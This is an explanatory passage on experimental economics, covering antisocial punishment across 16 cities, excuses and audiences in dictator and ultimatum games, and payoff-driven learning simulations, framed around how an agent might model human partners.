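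Andrews's online appendix further breaks down the fines by how much the punisher and the target each contributed. Low contributors, who gave 1 to 9 tokens, fined full contributors in 38 percent of cases in the two Arabic-speaking cities, 32 percent in Seoul and Chengdu, 23 percent in the German, Swiss and Danish cities, and 9 percent in the English-speaking cities. Low contributors thus fine generous people fairly often in several places where punishment works well, but they do less damage there, partly because there are fewer of them. The Arabic-speaking cities stand out because full contributors there fined other full contributors in 33 percent of cases, compared with no more than 4 percent anywhere else.

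Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, defined antisocial punishment differently, as fines on anyone who contributed at least the group average. This barely changed the ranking of the cities. In the eight cities with the least antisocial punishment, a person's next contribution rose by about 0.9 tokens for each token that higher contributors spent on fining them. The rise was about half as large in the other eight cities. After antisocial fines, contributions fell slightly in both sets of cities.

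The weaker reaction may come from confusion about what a fine means. In the more cooperative cities, a low contributor who was fined could be about 90 percent sure that the fine came from someone who had contributed more, compared with about 75 percent in the less cooperative cities. An agent that uses fines to teach its partners to contribute will therefore have less effect when they also receive many other fines, and it may not learn why, since it cannot see who sent those fines.

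Averages by city also hide large differences between individuals. Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, fitted a statistical model that sorts players by how they punish, and found two types. About 65 percent of players fined only free-riders, while the other 35 percent also fined people who contributed as much as they did or more. The second type made up 59 percent of players in the Arabic-speaking cities and around 20 percent in the English-speaking, Northern European and East Asian ones. In the Southern European cities, Athens and Istanbul, only 24 percent of players were of this type, but spending on antisocial punishment was the second highest of any region, so a minority must have fined heavily.

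Groups made up only of people who fined everyone earned 15.00 tokens per person per round, compared with 25.49 in groups with no such people. Both figures include the fines used to sort the players, so some of this difference comes from the sorting itself. Still, 15 tokens is less than the 20 each player would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished.

### Why people fine contributors

Revenge has the most direct support. A fined free-rider does not know who imposed the fine, but high contributors are the most likely source. Herrmann and colleagues found that players spent more on antisocial punishment after a round in which others had fined them, even after controlling for everyone's contributions. The effect was clear in seven cities and weaker in two. It was also positive in another six, but could have been due to chance, and it was slightly negative in one.

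However, revenge for earlier fines cannot be the only motive, because people also punish antisocially when there have been none. Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, examined an experiment in which 265 people in Russia and Switzerland played a single round in groups of three. Sixty of them, or 23 percent, fined someone who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some may have been retaliating in advance against people they expected to fine them.

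Low contributors may also resent people who make them look bad, which psychologists call do-gooder derogation. If this were the main motive, the most generous people should receive the largest antisocial fines, but in most cities these fines were smaller when the target had contributed more. Andrews's figures offer the idea some support. Across all the cities, low contributors spent an average of 0.48 tokens on fining one another, 0.63 on people who gave 10 to 19 tokens and 0.76 on people who gave everything. Revenge would produce the same pattern, though, since full contributors do much of the fining.

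A third motive is competition for rank. A fine costs the punisher one token and the target three, so the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target. In a two-person game, that helps anyone who wants to finish ahead. The experiments described earlier on the price of fines fit this motive well, since non-cooperators stopped fining cooperators once fines no longer changed the gap between them. But as Thöni points out, in a group of four the punisher also loses one token relative to each of the other two players, which cancels the gain. A player who compares himself equally with everyone therefore gains nothing from the fine, though one who wants to beat a particular rival can still gain.

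In 14 of the 16 cities and in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, the players who earned most before punishment also spent most on antisocial fines. In the 2002 experiment, the top earners in each group caused 78 percent of the losses from such fines. They were already ahead, so they cannot have been punishing to catch up. Thöni suggests that some people may enjoy reducing what others have, and that top earners can best afford it.

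Another possible explanation for antisocial punishment is that people punish anyone who departs from what most of the group does. If so, cooperators should be punished more where cooperation is rare. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) tested this by varying how many partners cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Antisocial punishment instead increased when cooperation was common, although pressure to conform may be stronger in larger groups. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had players memorize numbers during a public goods game. A heavier memory load increased antisocial punishment but did not affect the punishment of free-riders. Some antisocial punishment may therefore be an impulse that people would hold back if they had time to think.

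Revenge explains more of the evidence than any other single motive, but no experiment has cleanly separated the motives. The difference matters for an agent because it can reduce the fines against it by fining less if its partners are taking revenge, but not if they enjoy doing damage.

### Norms, law and trust

Herrmann and colleagues used national statistics to explain the differences between cities. They measured each country's norms of civic cooperation with the World Values Survey, which asks people how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they are not entitled to or avoid paying a fare. They measured the rule of law with an index that covers the courts, the police, contracts and crime. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of cheating and where the rule of law was weaker. People punished free-riders more severely in countries with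 stronger disapproval of cheating, but the rule of law made no clear difference to that punishment.

In these games, private punishment worked better where the rule of law was stronger, although one might expect people to rely on it more where the courts are weak. The statistical evidence for this link is weaker than it looks, because the analysis draws on thousands of individual decisions and treats each group of four as independent, while the country scores can take at most 15 different values. Some countries also fit the pattern poorly. Turkey, for example, has the strongest civic norms in the survey figures that Balliet and Van Lange use, yet students in Istanbul contributed only 7.1 tokens with punishment and fined contributors more than students in most other cities did.

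Balliet and Van Lange examined trust instead, meaning the share of a country's people who say that most others can be trusted. In their pooled results, punishment worked better in high-trust countries, and the link held up when they allowed for national wealth, inequality and democracy. This fits the prediction that punishment works best where people count on one another to contribute and to fine those who don't. It was also plausible that punishment would matter most in low-trust countries, where people expect others to contribute only if they have to.

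But trust alone explained only 11 percent of the variation in the effect of punishment. The United States and Ukraine have almost the same trust score, but punishment raised contributions by 0.81 standard deviations in the American studies and by 0.08 in the Ukrainian one. Saudi Arabia has the third-highest score of the 18 countries, yet punishment did not raise contributions there. This analysis is also not an independent check on the 16-city study, because twelve of the countries contributed a single result each, and ten of those results came from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter.

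Gächter and colleagues sorted the cities into six cultural areas and found that contributions and punishment were largely similar within an area but clearly different between areas. Knowing how people play in Zurich would therefore help an agent in Copenhagen, but it wouldn't help much in Muscat.

The agent would also need to know which game people are playing, because a population's level of antisocial punishment can change with the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games with players from Southern Europe. In the standard public goods game, antisocial punishment damaged cooperation, as it had in Athens. In the other game, the group's result depended on its lowest contribution, so one person holding back hurt everyone. People punished less in that game, contributions rose substantially and the groups ended up better off.

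### What students can tell us about societies

In 2010, Henrich and colleagues argued that psychologists and economists had generalized about humanity from an unusual group, people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Western participants appear in most behavioural experiments, and they were often at one end of the range in the comparisons Henrich and colleagues collected.

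The 16-city study supports the warning. Researchers had concluded from Western samples that punishment reliably sustains cooperation, but this was not true in several other places. Yet the WEIRD label is a poor predictor of where punishment fails. China is neither Western nor a democracy, and it was much poorer than Denmark, but punishment raised contributions about as much in Chengdu as in Copenhagen. Greece is a Western democracy, but punishment failed to raise contributions in Athens. An engineer who collected data from one WEIRD city and one non-WEIRD city could easily misjudge both groups of countries.

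Students also do not represent the general population of their countries. Using similar students everywhere made the cities easier to compare, but the results for Riyadh describe well-off young people at a university, not Saudis in general. Students may be more alike across countries than whole populations are, in which case the study understates the differences between those populations. The samples are also small. The 44 students in Athens formed only 11 groups, and because the members of a group influence one another for ten rounds, a few quarrelsome groups could noticeably lower the average.

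Samples from the same country can differ too. Balliet and Van Lange list four Russian samples from a single study by Gächter and Herrmann, all of which played one round. The effect of punishment ranged from −0.17 to 0.18 standard deviations. This range is about as large as the difference between the Russian and Swiss samples in Gächter and Herrmann's earlier work.

### Moving an agent from one group of people to another

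Andrews's figures can be used to estimate what these differences would cost an agent. Suppose a developer fits an agent to players in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. It always contributes 20 tokens, and it fines others the average amounts that full contributors in those cities did: 3.14 tokens for someone who gave nothing, 2.45 for someone who gave 1 to 9 and 0.85 for someone who gave 10 to 19. It does not fine full contributors. The developer then moves it to Riyadh and Muscat. The table shows how many tokens the average partner spends on fining a full contributor, according to Andrews. The agent loses three tokens for each token a partner spends on fining it.

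| What the partner contributed | English-speaking cities | Arabic-speaking cities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1.31 |
| 1–9 | 0.32 | 1.19 |
| 10–19 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 2.53 |

If all three partners contribute 20 tokens, the agent earns 32 before fines. In the English-speaking cities, it loses 3 × 3 × 0.09 = 0.81 and keeps 31.19. In the Arabic-speaking cities, it loses 3 × 3 × 2.53 = 22.77 and keeps 9.23, about 22 tokens less for the same behavior among equally generous partners.

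Partners in Riyadh and Muscat are usually less generous than that. If they contribute 0, 5 and 15 tokens, the agent receives 16 from the pot and spends 6.44 on fining them, which leaves 9.56. If they fine the agent at the English-speaking rates, it loses another 2.46 and ends the round with 7.10. At the Arabic-speaking rates, it loses 10.50 and ends with −0.94.

The agent's policy is also no longer the best one available. A free-rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens before fines. In the English-speaking cities, each of the others spends 3.14 on fining him, so he ends with 15.74, about half of what the agent gets by contributing. In the Arabic-speaking cities, each spends 1.80, so he ends with 27.80, three times what the agent gets. The agent's regret there is therefore at least 18.57 tokens per round.

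The figure of 2.53 comes from only 94 cases and may be too high. But even if full contributors spent just 1.00 on fining the agent, the lowest number in that column, the agent would earn 23 and free-riding would still pay better. The calculation covers a single round and ignores how partners would react later. Over ten rounds, free-riding might well leave the whole group worse off.

A model that assumes selfish players would not have predicted these losses. Selfish players would fine a partner only to raise that partner's later contributions, but antisocial fines tend to be followed by lower contributions.

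Inequity aversion does no better. Take four players who have all contributed 20 and earned 32. If one of them spends a token on fining another, she falls to 31, her target falls to 29 and the other two stay at 32. She is now one token behind two people and two tokens ahead of a third. With three other players, Fehr and Schmidt's formula divides α and β by three, so her utility changes by

−1 − 2α/3 − 2β/3.

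This is negative for every α and β the model allows. If her target had contributed more than she had, he would already have been earning less than she was, and the fine would have widened the gap between them.

Thöni worked out one exception. Suppose three players can each spend one token to remove three from someone else, and the pot returns half a token to each player for every token in it. Two contribute all 20 of their tokens and the third contributes nothing, so they earn 20, 20 and 40. One of the contributors is strongly inequity-averse, with an α of 4 and a β of 0.6. If she fines the free-rider until he earns no more than she does, both end with 10, but she is now 10 behind the other contributor, who paid for none of the fines, and her utility is −10. If she instead fines both of them until everyone has zero, her utility rises to zero. So the model does predict some fines on cooperators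 who leave the punishing to others.

But such fines would be expected only from people who are not already the top earners, and only together with fines on someone richer. Antisocial punishment rarely fits this pattern. Across the 16 cities, about 75 percent of players who fined an equal or higher contributor in a given round fined no free-rider in that round, and the share was above half in every city.

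An agent that had to play in all these places would need a model of its partners that includes people who fine everyone. If groups form at random and the shares estimated by Bruhin and colleagues are right, at least one of its three partners will be such a person 93 percent of the time in the Arabic-speaking cities, and 44 percent of the time where these people are rarest. About three-quarters of players stayed in the same category from the first five rounds to the last five, so an agent could learn something useful from early fines if it knew who had sent them. Players in these experiments could not find out, so the agent would have to judge the group as a whole.

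## Experiments that vary excuses and audiences

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, only final earnings matter, so a person with a given α and β should make the same choice between the same sums of money no matter who is watching or what excuses are available. The mini-ultimatum games showed that responders' choices depend on more than final earnings, and dictators' choices do too. Many dictators who share money in the standard game stop sharing when they have an excuse or can hide their choice.

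### A button that reveals the other person's payoff

Economists call such an excuse moral wiggle room, after an experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). In the basic version, a dictator chose between taking $6 and leaving the recipient $1, or splitting $10 evenly. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74 percent chose the even split.

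In another version, the recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the original ones or the same ones swapped around.

| | Option A (dictator/recipient) | Option B (dictator/recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | $6/$1 | $5/$5 |
| Shared interests | $6/$5 | $5/$1 |

Dictators could see their own payoffs and could click a button to see the recipient's for free, but 44 percent did not click. Only 37 percent of the dictators who faced the conflicting payoffs chose B, half the rate in the basic version. Most of those who had clicked chose B, and all of those who had not clicked chose A.

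A fixed dislike of inequality cannot produce this drop. In the basic version, A is worth 6 − 5β to the dictator and B is worth 5, so he chooses B if β is above 0.2. In Fehr and Schmidt's table, 70 percent of people are above that value, close to the 74 percent who chose B. Now suppose the dictator does not know the recipient's payoffs. If he chooses A without looking, he is either 5 or 1 ahead, which is worth 6 − 3β on average. If he looks first, he can choose B when interests conflict and A when they don't, which is worth 5.5 − 0.5β on average. Looking is better if β is above 0.2, the same threshold as before. Everyone who would choose B in the basic version should therefore look, and the share choosing B when interests conflict should stay at 74 percent.

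Some people may not have bothered to click, or may not have wanted to wait for their money. People also tend to judge a harmful omission, such as not clicking, less harshly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009) removed these differences in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Their dictators had to open one of two folders, one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. The share choosing B fell from 78 percent to 22 percent, though these figures are rough because the experiment had only 27 dictators. Unlike in the original experiment, most of those who looked and found conflicting payoffs still chose A.

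The best estimate of the effect comes from *Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues. It combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. Forty percent of participants avoided the information, and the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by an average of 15.6 percentage points, less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

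### Paying to leave unseen

Some dictators will even pay to avoid the game. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked dictators to divide $10 and then unexpectedly offered them $9 to leave instead. If they accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Eleven of 40 dictators took the $9, as did nine of 21 in a repeat of the experiment.

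No β below 1 can explain the choice to leave, because leaving is worth 9(1 − β), while staying and keeping everything is worth 10(1 − β). A dictator who cares about the recipient can also do better by staying, since he can keep $9 and give the recipient the other dollar.

The researchers suspected that dictators left the game to avoid the recipient's expectations. They tested this with a private version in which recipients would never know where any extra money came from. Only one of 24 dictators paid to leave. If people left merely to escape a hard decision, or because the experimenter had suggested it, they should have left the private game too.

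Dana and colleagues propose a formula based on expectations. A dictator who has X to divide and gives m gets a utility of

U = X − m − a·|μ − m|,

where μ is the amount he thinks the recipient expects and a is how much he cares about that expectation. Suppose μ is $5. With a = 0.5, giving nothing is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and giving $5 is worth 5, so he gives nothing. But leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who knows nothing expects nothing. With a above 1, he gives $5 if he has to play, but would also rather leave.

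The formula explains why both givers and non-givers left, but it predicts that every giver would leave. In fact, 26 of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something stayed and gave it. They may have cared about the recipient, or thought that sneaking away would be wrong.

### An option to take

Another way to change behaviour is to add options more selfish than giving nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5 to keep or share. In other versions, the dictator could also take some of the recipient's money.

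| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator who would rather give a dollar than keep everything should like taking a dollar even less. Dictators who had given nothing might now take, but the share of givers should stay at 71 percent. Bardsley, whose experiment predates List's, let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two, and also found less giving when taking was allowed.

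When the players had earned their money, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took. A model based only on the sums would also fail to predict this, because the sums were the same when the money was unearned.

### Who is watching

In most dictator games, the recipient does not know who the dictator is, but the experimenter does. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991 working paper, journal version 1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues questioned whether generous offers show a taste for fairness. The team then ran double-blind games, in which the experimenter cannot link choices to people either. *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1999) reports that more than 60 percent of dictators in these games kept everything and none gave half. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) cites an experiment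 by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren that combined anonymity with earned money and high stakes, in which 97 percent of dictators kept everything.

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, turned the concern for an audience into a model. A dictator who gives a share x of the money has a utility of

U = F(1 − x, m) + t·G(x − ½).

F rises with the money the dictator keeps and with m, how fair the audience thinks he is. G is highest at an equal split, and t is how much he cares about fairness. The audience sees his gift, x, but not t, so he can look fairer by giving more. That stops working at one half, because giving more than half makes the outcome unequal again, so those who care most about fairness all give exactly half. Giving slightly less would save a little money but make the dictator look much less fair, so almost nobody does it. This matches many dictator games,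 in which gifts cluster at half and few fall just below it.

The model also predicts that people will act selfishly when observers might attribute the result to chance. To test this, Andreoni and Bernheim had 59 dictators divide $20, with everyone's identity and payoffs announced at the end. With a known probability, chance overruled the dictator and gave one player a fixed small amount ($0 for some pairs and $1 for others) and the other player the rest. Observers could not tell whether a dictator or chance had produced a result.

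When chance never intervened, 69 percent of the dictators in the $1 group split the money equally and 3 percent gave $1. When it intervened three-quarters of the time, 34 percent split equally and 48 percent gave $1. In the $0 group, nobody gave $1, and more dictators gave nothing as chance intervened more often. Dictators knew when their own choice would count, so someone who cared only about payoffs would have ignored the probability that chance would intervene. The people who gave $1 seem to have chosen it because others might attribute the amount to chance.

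People can also appear to share equally while keeping more for themselves when recipients don't know how much money there is. Ockenfels and Werner ran a dictator game through a German newspaper in which the sum was either 1,000 or 3,000 euros. Spiekermann reports that 7.6 percent of dictators with the larger sum gave exactly 500 euros, half of the smaller sum, when the recipient would not learn which sum it was, compared with only 2.6 percent when the recipient would find out.

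Pictures of eyes influence giving much less than real observers do. Haley and Fessler reported in 2005 that stylized eyes on a computer screen made dictators more generous. But Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), combined experiments on the effect in two meta-analyses and found no reliable change in how much people gave or whether they gave at all. This counts against the idea that people respond automatically to anything resembling a face. It is consistent with the social-image model, because a picture cannot form an opinion of anyone.

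### Image, self-image and norms

Concern for how one appears to others explains why dictators leave the ordinary game but not the private one, and why they choose the same allocation that chance might have imposed. Unlike a model with fixed α and β, it predicts that giving depends on what observers can see and what else could have caused the outcome. But it does not easily explain Larson and Capra's result, in which about half of the dictators avoided the information even though nobody could link them to their choices.

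That result fits better with a concern for self-image. If people want to think of themselves as fair, they learn less about their own character from a choice made in ignorance. We would therefore expect them to avoid information that a person who cared only about payoffs would always want, and they might even pay to avoid it. In later experiments, as expected, some people paid to remain ignorant, and many wanted to see the other person's payoff after they had chosen but not before.

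People can also protect their self-image by changing their minds about what is fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow in which two people stuffed the same number of envelopes, but the dictator, who would divide their joint earnings, was paid at a higher rate for an openly arbitrary reason. Dictators kept 59 percent of the earnings on average. They then divided money between two strangers in the same positions and again tended to favour the better-paid one, although they had nothing to gain. People who had not first divided money for themselves split the strangers' earnings equally. The first group seem to have persuaded themselves that higher pay meant a stronger claim. If people were acting on a fixed dislike of inequality, dividing their own money first would not change how they divided the strangers' money.

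A third possibility is that people follow whatever norm the situation brings to mind. Someone who receives money and a request to share it may infer that giving nothing would be rude. If they could also take money from the other person, giving nothing looks restrained, which is how List interprets his results. Norm models predict that options nobody chooses can still change behaviour, and that work and ownership matter even when the sums stay the same. These models can also explain wilful ignorance without assuming that people care about their image. Spiekermann argues that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that someone would otherwise be harmed.

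A norm can explain any result if researchers decide what the norm was after seeing the result. Krupka and Weber avoided this problem in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) by measuring norms separately. They asked people to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was and paid them for matching the most common rating. These ratings, together with a concern for money, predicted how giving changed across several versions of the dictator game. The weight that people put on appropriateness was also fairly constant across experiments. So people may have stable preferences about acting appropriately rather than about final payoffs.

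The three accounts overlap, because breaking a norm can damage a person's image only if the norm exists. None of them explains every result. Concern for image best explains why people leave the game, self-image why they choose to stay ignorant in double-blind games, and norms why adding an option to take money changes how much they give.

### How much fairness survives an excuse

Defenders of stable preferences can point out that many people do not use the excuses. In the experiments that Vu and colleagues combined, 60 percent of participants looked at the information. A third of Andreoni and Bernheim's $1 group still split equally when chance decided the outcome three-quarters of the time and could have hidden a selfish choice. In the private game, where recipients did not know that anyone was dividing money, 13 of 24 dictators initially chose to give something, including six who chose to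 give half.

Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared an ordinary double-blind game with one in which recipients did not know they were in an experiment or where the money came from. Dictators gave about as much in both, so those who still give in double-blind games do not seem to do it for the recipient's approval.

These dictators knew they were in an experiment, though. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a field study in which people who did not know they were being studied received gambling chips and could share them with a stranger. None of the 60 shared any. The article warns against reading too much into one study of one population. People who come into money in public may also feel no obligation to share it with whoever is nearby. If so, the result would reflect a different norm and would not prove that laboratory giving is fake.

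### Are rejections more stable than gifts?

The evidence so far is about giving, but an agent that proposes splits has to predict rejections. Rejections may vary less than giving does when excuses and audiences change. Although accepting a low offer is the selfish choice, hardly anyone would blame a responder for it, so she doesn't need an excuse.

Some evidence supports this. In *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (2014), Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues gave people an excuse not to respond in kind to how another player had treated them. Players could repay trust in one game, and in the other they could also pay to punish someone who had taken money from them. The excuse did not reduce reciprocal behaviour in either game, although a similar excuse reduced giving in a dictator game. In the impunity game described earlier, people also rejected offers about as often when the proposer would never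 learn of the rejection.

Rejections vary greatly with the proposer's excuse. In the mini-ultimatum games, responders rejected an 8/2 split far less often when the proposer had no fairer option. In *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (2013), Conrads and Irlenbusch similarly found that responders accepted almost all offers, even unfavourable ones, from proposers who had no way of seeing what the offer was worth to the responder. Larger sums also reduce rejections but leave offers almost unchanged.

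So the claim is true only in a narrow sense. Responders seem less inclined than dictators to use excuses of their own, but they pay close attention to whether the proposer has one. Proposers and responders may also disagree about what counts as an excuse. Spiekermann describes an ultimatum game by Bicchieri and Chavez in which the proposer could choose an equal split, an 8/2 split or a coin toss between the two. The coin toss seemed fair to 81 percent of proposers but only 51 percent of responders. Proposers overestimated how many responders would call it fair, guessing 76 percent.

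### Handing the decision to a machine

Delegating to an AI system gives people a new way to distance themselves from a selfish choice. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants could lie to earn more, because higher reported die rolls earned more money. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Only 12 to 16 percent asked for full honesty.

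Honesty fell less when people had to write explicit rules for the machine. This suggests that vagueness is part of the excuse, since a person can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. However, the experiment measured cheating at the experimenters' expense, not unfairness to another player. The result makes it plausible, but does not show, that people would also ask for harsher splits through a machine than they would propose in person.

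### What a partner model needs to know

If these results hold, a model that predicts people's choices from payoffs alone will make errors even when its average α and β are correct. Suppose an agent is the recipient in Dana, Weber and Kuang's game with conflicting payoffs. If it learned from the basic version, in which 74 percent of dictators chose B, it will expect an average of 0.74 × 5 + 0.26 × 1 = $3.96. When dictators can choose not to look, only 37 percent choose B, and the agent will receive an average of $2.48.

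To predict this difference, the model must include what the person can see and can avoid seeing, all the available options (including any to take money or leave), and whether the players earned the money. It must also include who will learn of the outcome and whether the person could blame it on chance, ignorance or a machine. For responders, it must include what the proposer knew and could have offered instead.

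An agent could use measured norms to summarize some of this, by combining ratings of how appropriate each action is with an estimate of how much its partner cares about appropriateness. The ratings would have to come from people in the partner's role, because proposers and responders disagreed about the coin toss. They would probably also have to come from the partner's society, because punishment varied so much across the 16 cities.

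An agent could also use such a model to change the situation. For example, before its partner chose, the agent could say how much it would receive from each option, so that the partner could no longer claim ignorance.

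## Simulations of payoff-driven learners in the ultimatum game

In simulations, two agents that care only about their own payoffs often settle on more generous offers than the tiny ones we might expect, which the responder would always accept. Some researchers have therefore asked whether people, too, make fair offers and refuse unfair ones because of what they have learned, rather than because they care about fairness.

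### Learning in large populations

Gale and colleagues simulated a large population of proposers and another of responders, whose members meet at random. Strategies that earn more than the population's average spread, and those that earn less become rarer. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, puts this as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, πᵢ is what that strategy earns on average and π̄ is the average for the whole population. The left side is the speed at which the share changes. The equation can also describe learning. Gale and colleagues derive it from a model in which people who earn less than they had hoped copy someone chosen at random.

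A version with only two offers shows how it works. The sum is 4. A high offer gives both players 2, and everyone accepts it. A low offer gives the responder 1 and the proposer 3, but some responders refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. Let x be the share of proposers who offer high and y the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A high offer earns 2 and a low one earns 3y on average, so low offers pay better only if y is above two-thirds. Responders who accept low offers earn 1 more than refusers each time they receive one, which happens with probability 1 − x. The equations become

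dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Suppose half of the proposers offer high and 30 percent of responders would accept a low offer. High offers earn 2 and low offers 0.9, for an average of 1.45. If each step applies the full rate of change, the share of high offers rises by 0.5 × (2 − 1.45) = 0.275, to 77.5 percent. Accepters earn 1.5 and refusers 1, for an average of 1.15, so the share of accepters rises by 0.3 × (1.5 − 1.15) = 0.105, to 40.5 percent. The table continues this example and adds a second one in which 60 percent of responders start as accepters.

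| Step | Offer high (30% start) | Accept low (30% start) | Offer high (60% start) | Accept low (60% start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 40.5% | 55.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 91.2% | 45.9% | 51.0% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 48.1% | 40.2% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 49.1% | 24.4% | 94.6% |

In the first example, low offers almost disappear while about half of the responders would still refuse them. When nobody makes low offers, being willing to refuse them doesn't reduce a responder's payoff, so the share of responders who would accept them stops growing before it reaches two-thirds. In the second example, that share passes two-thirds early, low offers become worthwhile, and the population moves towards the selfish split.

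### Mistakes that keep a threat alive

The generous outcome looks fragile. If proposers sometimes make low offers by mistake, refusers lose a little each time, and accepters could slowly spread until low offers pay. Gale and colleagues tested this by assuming that a small fraction δ of each population confuses the game with another one and learns the wrong strategy:

dxᵢ/dt = (1 − δ)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δ(θᵢ − xᵢ),

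where θᵢ is the chance that a confused player ends up with strategy i. Each population has its own δ.

Proposers' mistakes produce low offers, which reward accepters. Responders' mistakes pull their population towards an even mix of accepters and refusers, against which a low offer earns only 1.5. When all mistakes are rare, high offers can survive if responders make mistakes more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers (the exact figure is 3 + 2√2). If they make mistakes ten times as often, the populations can settle with about 53 percent of responders willing to accept a low offer. A low offer then earns 1.59, so proposers keep making high offers.

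In the full game, with a sum of 40 and every strategy equally common at the start, the offer that survived also depended on whether proposers or responders made more mistakes. When 1 percent of proposers were confused, the final offer was 9 if 10 percent of responders were confused, 7 if 1 percent were, 3 if 0.1 percent were and 1 if 0.01 percent were. Equal rates of confusion were enough to sustain an offer of 7, so the threshold of 5.8 from the game with two offers does not apply to the full game. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that such small games are more useful when theorists relate them explicitly to the full game, which contains a separate small game for each equilibrium other than the selfish one.

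Gale and colleagues expect responders to make more mistakes than proposers, because people pay less attention when little is at stake and a responder facing low offers has little to gain. When they let the error rate depend on the stakes, the final offer was 9 in all 16 settings they report.

The final offer is 22.5 percent of the sum, well below the 40 percent that people offer on average. Gale and colleagues warn against taking this number seriously, because it depends on what confused responders do. It falls if they mostly accept very low offers. The result also depends on the payoffs. If a low offer in the small game earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would earn 2.5 on average against an even mix of responders, and high offers would disappear.

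Other models of imitation end at the selfish split. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023), simulated people copy high earners but know nothing about one another's past play. They drift towards offering nothing and accepting anything, although earlier work had found fairer outcomes when players knew which offers others had accepted. Cimpeanu and Stewart then added artificial agents, which took part in a tenth of the interactions and rewarded higher offers and higher minimum acceptable offers. Depending on the starting point, the simulated people became fair to everyone, stayed selfish, or made fair deals with the artificial agents while rejecting all offers from one another.

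### Learning from one's own payoffs

Participants in an experiment usually can't see what others earn, so they have no successful strategy to copy. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used a rule that needs only a player's own payoffs. Each player has a number qₖ, called a propensity, for every strategy k. When a strategy earns x, its propensity rises by x:

qₖ(t + 1) = qₖ(t) + x.

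The others stay the same, and the chance of playing k is qₖ divided by the sum of all the propensities.

Roth and Erev applied the rule to a game with a sum of 10 and offers from 1 to 9. If a player's nine strategies start with equal propensities that sum to 10, each has an 11 percent chance of being chosen. If a proposer offers 5 and the responder accepts, the propensity for that offer rises from 1.11 to 6.11, and its chance becomes 6.11/15, or 41 percent. If a responder whose minimum acceptable offer is 1 accepts an offer of 1, the propensity for that minimum rises only to 2.11, and its chance to 2.11/11, or 19 percent. Responders learn slowly to accept low offers because those offers pay so little. Proposers learn faster which offers succeed, and most give up low offers before responders have learned to accept them.

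Very long-run behavior depends on the details of the learning rule. In one version, players drop any strategy whose chance of being played falls below 1 percent. After 100,000 rounds from random starting propensities, the lowest offer was the most common one in only 5 of 100 runs. In another version, players sometimes try neighbouring strategies and gradually forget old payoffs. The most common offer was then 1 or 2 in 92 of 100 runs, and all five runs that continued to a million rounds ended at 1. The versions gave similar results for the first several thousand rounds, which Roth and Erev argue is the period to compare with experiments.

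Roth and Erev used data from Israel, Japan, the United States and Slovenia, where people had played ten rounds against changing opponents. The most common first-round offer was half in all four countries. Roth and Erev took the starting propensities from each country's first two rounds, then simulated play with the learning rule. The simulated results below are for the version of the rule with forgetting.

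| Country | People's most common offer in round 10 | Runs with a most common offer below half, after 10 rounds | The same, after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 40% | 49% | 94% |
| Japan | 40% and 45% | 16% | 52% |
| United States | 50% | 10% | 64% |
| Slovenia | 50% | 1% | 31% |

The rule correctly predicts that offers fall soonest in Israel and fall least in Slovenia. It is less accurate for Japan, partly because the simplified game counts a 45 percent offer as half.

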